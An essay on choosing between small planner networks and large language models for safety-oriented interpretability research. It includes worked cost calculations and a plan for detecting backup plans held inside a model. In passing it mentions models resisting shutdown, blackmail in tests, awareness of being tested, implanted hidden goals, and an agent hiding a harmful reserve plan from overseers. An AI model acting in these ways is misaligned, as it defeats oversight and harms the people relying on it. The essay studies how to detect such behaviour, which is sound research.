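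Researchers can explore a model of any size, but experiments on a small planner run faster. Researchers who can rerun an experiment in minutes can test many more guesses in two weeks than those who have to wait for a large model, so they are more likely to know by the end whether they have found anything. However, their findings are much less likely to matter for safety than findings from a production-scale model, and the two-week limit doesn't change that.

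### Optimising the wrong thing

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a set of such cases and still miss every lie a model doesn't announce.

Lindsey's group had to deal with this in the Sonnet 4.5 work. The researchers could safely optimise their steering to suppress the model's awareness of being tested. If they had selected the steering that produced the most misbehaviour, the final rate would have measured how hard they had searched more than the model's tendencies. But suppressing awareness was not a sufficient guide, because many directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it blackmail anyone.

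Small planners carry the same risk, because a method tuned until it finds plans in the Sokoban network may depend on that network's square-by-square memory. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* tells researchers to keep asking how a proxy could diverge from the goal and what happens on different data, but it gives no general rule for recognising when the two have diverged. For a small planner, one reasonable precaution is to develop the method on one network and, only once it is finished, test it on another, such as the Sokoban ResNet or an agent that plays a different game. This takes little extra work and would catch the crudest failures, but it would not reveal whether Sokoban was the wrong proxy.

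### Access, computing power and time

Researchers outside the leading companies usually cannot read or edit a frontier model's internal activity. Even a leading company has this problem with its competitors' models. For example, the DeepMind team could only speculate about why some of OpenAI's coding models resisted shutdown, because it had no access to their internals.

With open models, the compute and data needed depend heavily on the method. Ma and Rui describe training transcoders as "effectively a second training run" for the model under study. They say this in passing and give no figures, but DeepMind's experience with autoencoders for Gemma 2 also suggests that such tools take a lot of compute. Activation patching needs no training. To patch the activity at one position and layer, Ma and Rui used five pairs of prompts with 20 samples each. Steering led them to the same conclusion,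 but they first had to run the model on 1,000 prompts to compute the directions, and they estimate that steering took ten to a hundred times as much data overall as patching.

Simple experiments that two students could run on a model with 70 billion parameters can take fewer resources than an elaborate analysis of a much smaller one. The small planner still has a clear advantage when the experiment involves training. For example, Taufeeque and colleagues trained twelve networks to find out why their agent paces.

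Researchers' skills matter too, though perhaps less than one would expect. The DeepMind team thinks designing a careful patching experiment is similar to choosing the right small edits to a prompt, since both require thinking of rival explanations and ruling them out. Someone who learns this skill on a Sokoban network can use it on a language model. The team recommends that less experienced researchers start with a tentative proxy task and revise it after a few days, because open-ended exploration requires better judgement about which leads to follow.

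The case for studying production-scale models is stronger if dangerous systems are expected soon, because findings about current models will have less time to go out of date. The team wants its research to be useful within about ten years, and gives extra weight to the possibility that transformative systems are only two to five years away. If they are decades away, researchers have more time to build up from small networks. Even then, the team would want frequent tests of progress, and it doubts that anyone can tell in advance which basic findings will last.

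### If AI systems run the experiments

AI systems that can do research would reduce the human labour needed to study models of any size. The DeepMind team reports that researchers have already systematised some interpretability investigations enough for agents to carry them out. With more of this work automated, computing power would become scarcer than labour, and small models use less of it.

*AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety* uses invented numbers to illustrate how more planning can reduce the total compute an experiment needs. Suppose an AI researcher needs 1,000 runs of its own network to plan an experiment, which then takes a million runs of a model of the same size. The total is 1,001,000 runs. With ten times as much planning, the AI researcher might find an equally informative experiment on a model that takes a hundredth of the compute to run.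 The planning would then take 10,000 runs and the experiment the equivalent of another 10,000, about a fiftieth of the original total.

The essay acknowledges that the smaller experiment would usually be less informative in practice, but predicts that it will at some point be worth spending a great deal of AI labour on shrinking experiments. Techniques that work for principled reasons, and so might generalise from weak models to strong ones, would then become more attractive.

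The essay makes an argument about future costs but reports no measurements. Its "small" models are roughly as capable as the language models available when it was written, so it supports studying models below the frontier far more than studying networks that play Sokoban. An AI researcher would choose a puzzle-playing network only if they could turn their question into one that studying such a network could answer.

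### Models between the two extremes

Open-weight language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters offer much of what small planners and production-scale models each lack. They work in language, and outsiders can read and edit all their activity. They also come in families of different sizes, so researchers can check whether a finding holds as models grow. Comparing models was essential to Ma and Rui's study, because testing only Gemma-3-27B might have led them to conclude that large language models keep a planned rhyme at the line break, and testing only Llama-3.1-70B might have led them to conclude the opposite.

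The same study shows the weakness of the middle option, which is that a finding may not carry over even between similar models. Models' awareness of being tested may be another example. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) states in its title that the cues that trigger this awareness change with model size. If so, a team that learned to suppress it in a small language model by changing the format of the tests could be unprepared for a larger one.

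Training can also give an open model a property it would otherwise lack. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, researchers can fine-tune a model on synthetic documents to study test awareness in open models, or to implant a hidden goal, as Marks and colleagues did. A model with an implanted goal is the obvious choice for testing whether a method can find a goal that a model does not reveal. It is less suitable for studying how goals arise, because its makers decided how it would get its goal.

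Researchers can also build language models to be easier to understand from the start, as Gao's group does. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* calls this "a very ambitious bet" and says it is still far from explaining the complex behaviour of the company's most powerful models. The DeepMind team sees some progress but no sign that the techniques will become efficient enough for frontier models. Models built this way suit a researcher who wants to study language and get a nearly complete explanation. They have no obvious advantage yet for studying long plans, because researchers have explained only simple behaviours in them.

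### A calculation with invented numbers

The choice depends on how likely a project is to get an answer, how likely that answer is to hold in the systems that matter, and how long the project takes. Suppose, with numbers invented for the purpose, that a team can choose between these two projects:

- A small-planner project takes 3 months, has a 0.6 chance of getting an answer, and has a 0.1 chance that the answer transfers.
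- A production-scale project takes 9 months, has a 0.1 chance of getting an answer, and has a 0.7 chance that the answer transfers.

Even the large project's answer has to transfer, because it concerns a model that will soon be out of date.

Multiplying the chances gives the small project a 6% chance of a useful result, or 2% per month. The large project has a 7% chance, or about 0.8% per month. Call the small project's chance of transfer p. It does better per month as long as

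0.6 × p / 3 > 0.1 × 0.7 / 9

which means that p must be greater than about 0.04.

*The pea the mouse and the LLM* criticizes the demand for proof that results from small models will apply to large language models, which its author hears whenever presenting such results. By this calculation, the demand is excessive, because a chance of only one in twenty that they apply would be enough. The essay recalls that when a reporter asked Judah Folkman what his discovery of two drugs that cured cancer in mice meant for cancer research, he said only that it was good news for mice with cancer. Doctors now use treatments that work on the same principle.

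But nobody can tell from the present record whether a Sokoban finding has a 0.02 or a 0.1 chance of transferring, and the better choice of project differs between the two. The choice also depends on how valuable each result is: with the original numbers, the large project is better if its result is worth more than about 2.6 times the small project's. A finding that corrects the safety assessment of a model with millions of users could easily be worth that much.

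A series of ten small projects takes 30 months. If each has an independent 6% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or 46%. But the findings may all depend on the same thing, such as whether large models store plans in a form that researchers can locate and edit. In that case, either all the findings transfer or none do. The team will almost certainly get some answers, but the chance that they are useful stays at about 10%.

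The table compares three ways of spending roughly the same amount of time. It treats the large projects as independent, but that assumption hardly matters for them because their main difficulty is getting any answer.

| Plan | Chance of a useful result if small projects transfer independently | The same if they all transfer or all fail |
|---|---|---|
| Ten small projects (30 months) | 46% | 10% |
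| Three large projects (27 months) | 20% | 20% |
| Four small and two large (30 months) | 32% | 22% |

If the findings from the small projects either all transfer or all fail to, the first project gives a 6% chance of success, three give 9.4%, and the next seven together add less than one percentage point. A team that doesn't know whether this is true of its projects should do a few and then turn to something else, unless it has evidence that the findings transfer. It can also vary the game and the architecture so that the projects depend less on one assumption. The best option is to test the first good answer on a larger model before starting the next nine projects.

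### Whether a model holds alternative plans before acting

Suppose, for example, that a team wants to know whether a model holds alternative plans before it acts. This could matter for safety because an agent might follow an acceptable plan while keeping a harmful one in case the first fails, and an overseer who could read only the leading plan would miss the harmful one. The long-term goal is to detect such backup plans in future agents.

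The team first decides what kind of lesson it is looking for. The most promising is a method for testing whether a model holds two plans or holds only one and would work out another if it had to. Another example of a trained network holding two routes until one suppresses the other would add little, because this has already been found in the Sokoban network. A mechanism that links neighbouring squares is also less promising, because it is unlikely to appear in a language model.

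The simplest method is to sample 100 continuations from the same point and count what the model does. A 60/40 split shows that both options are open, but a model with no plan, which decides at the last moment, could produce the same split. Sampling can also miss a plan. In the Sokoban level with two equally good routes, a network that always takes its most probable action would move down first every time, even though both routes were briefly active inside it. These limits are a reason to try a method that looks inside the model.

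The small planner is the right scale for developing that method because the team can build levels whose answer it knows. Some levels would have two good routes, and others would have only one until the team intervenes. On each level, the team suppresses the leading route early in the first step and counts the ticks the network takes to complete another. The network should complete a route that was already partly active sooner than one it has to build from nothing. The network and the labels for its channels already exist, so two weeks should be enough to learn whether the test separates the two kinds of level. If it doesn't, the team can extend the two-week limit once and then stop.

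The next step is to study Gemma-3-27B, which has open weights and in which Ma and Rui have already located the information it uses about an upcoming rhyme. The team can suppress the leading candidate at the line break after layer 30, where the original rhyme word has lost most of its influence. The model will then be less able to return to that word and compute a replacement, so if a replacement still appears, it is more likely that the model had already represented it before the suppression.

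Before running anything on Gemma, the team writes down its predictions. A probe at the line break ranks the words that the model might be planning to end on. The team predicts that when it suppresses the top-ranked word, the model will usually end the line on the second-ranked word, and the words before it will fit the new ending. The team also makes a rival forecast from sampling alone, using the second most common ending among 100 ordinary continuations. It might require the probe's forecast to be right in at least ten more couplets out of 100 than the sampling forecast, though that figure is arbitrary. Lines that no longer rhyme or make sense count for neither forecast.

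If the probe does no better than sampling, the project ends. The model might still hold two plans, but an overseer could learn as much by sampling, which takes less work and needs no access to the weights. If the probe does better, the result still applies only to words at the end of a line. The team could then test an agent that must choose between two equally short paths through a grid, where a search program can list the alternatives, before asking a company to run the test on a frontier agent.

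The team would have to start with a frontier model if it wanted to find out whether that particular model keeps a harmful plan in reserve when it believes nobody is testing it. Neither a Sokoban network nor Gemma's rhymes could answer that question. If the test works in Sokoban but fails on Gemma, the team should expect less from every other Sokoban project that relies on finding a plan in one place and editing it there.
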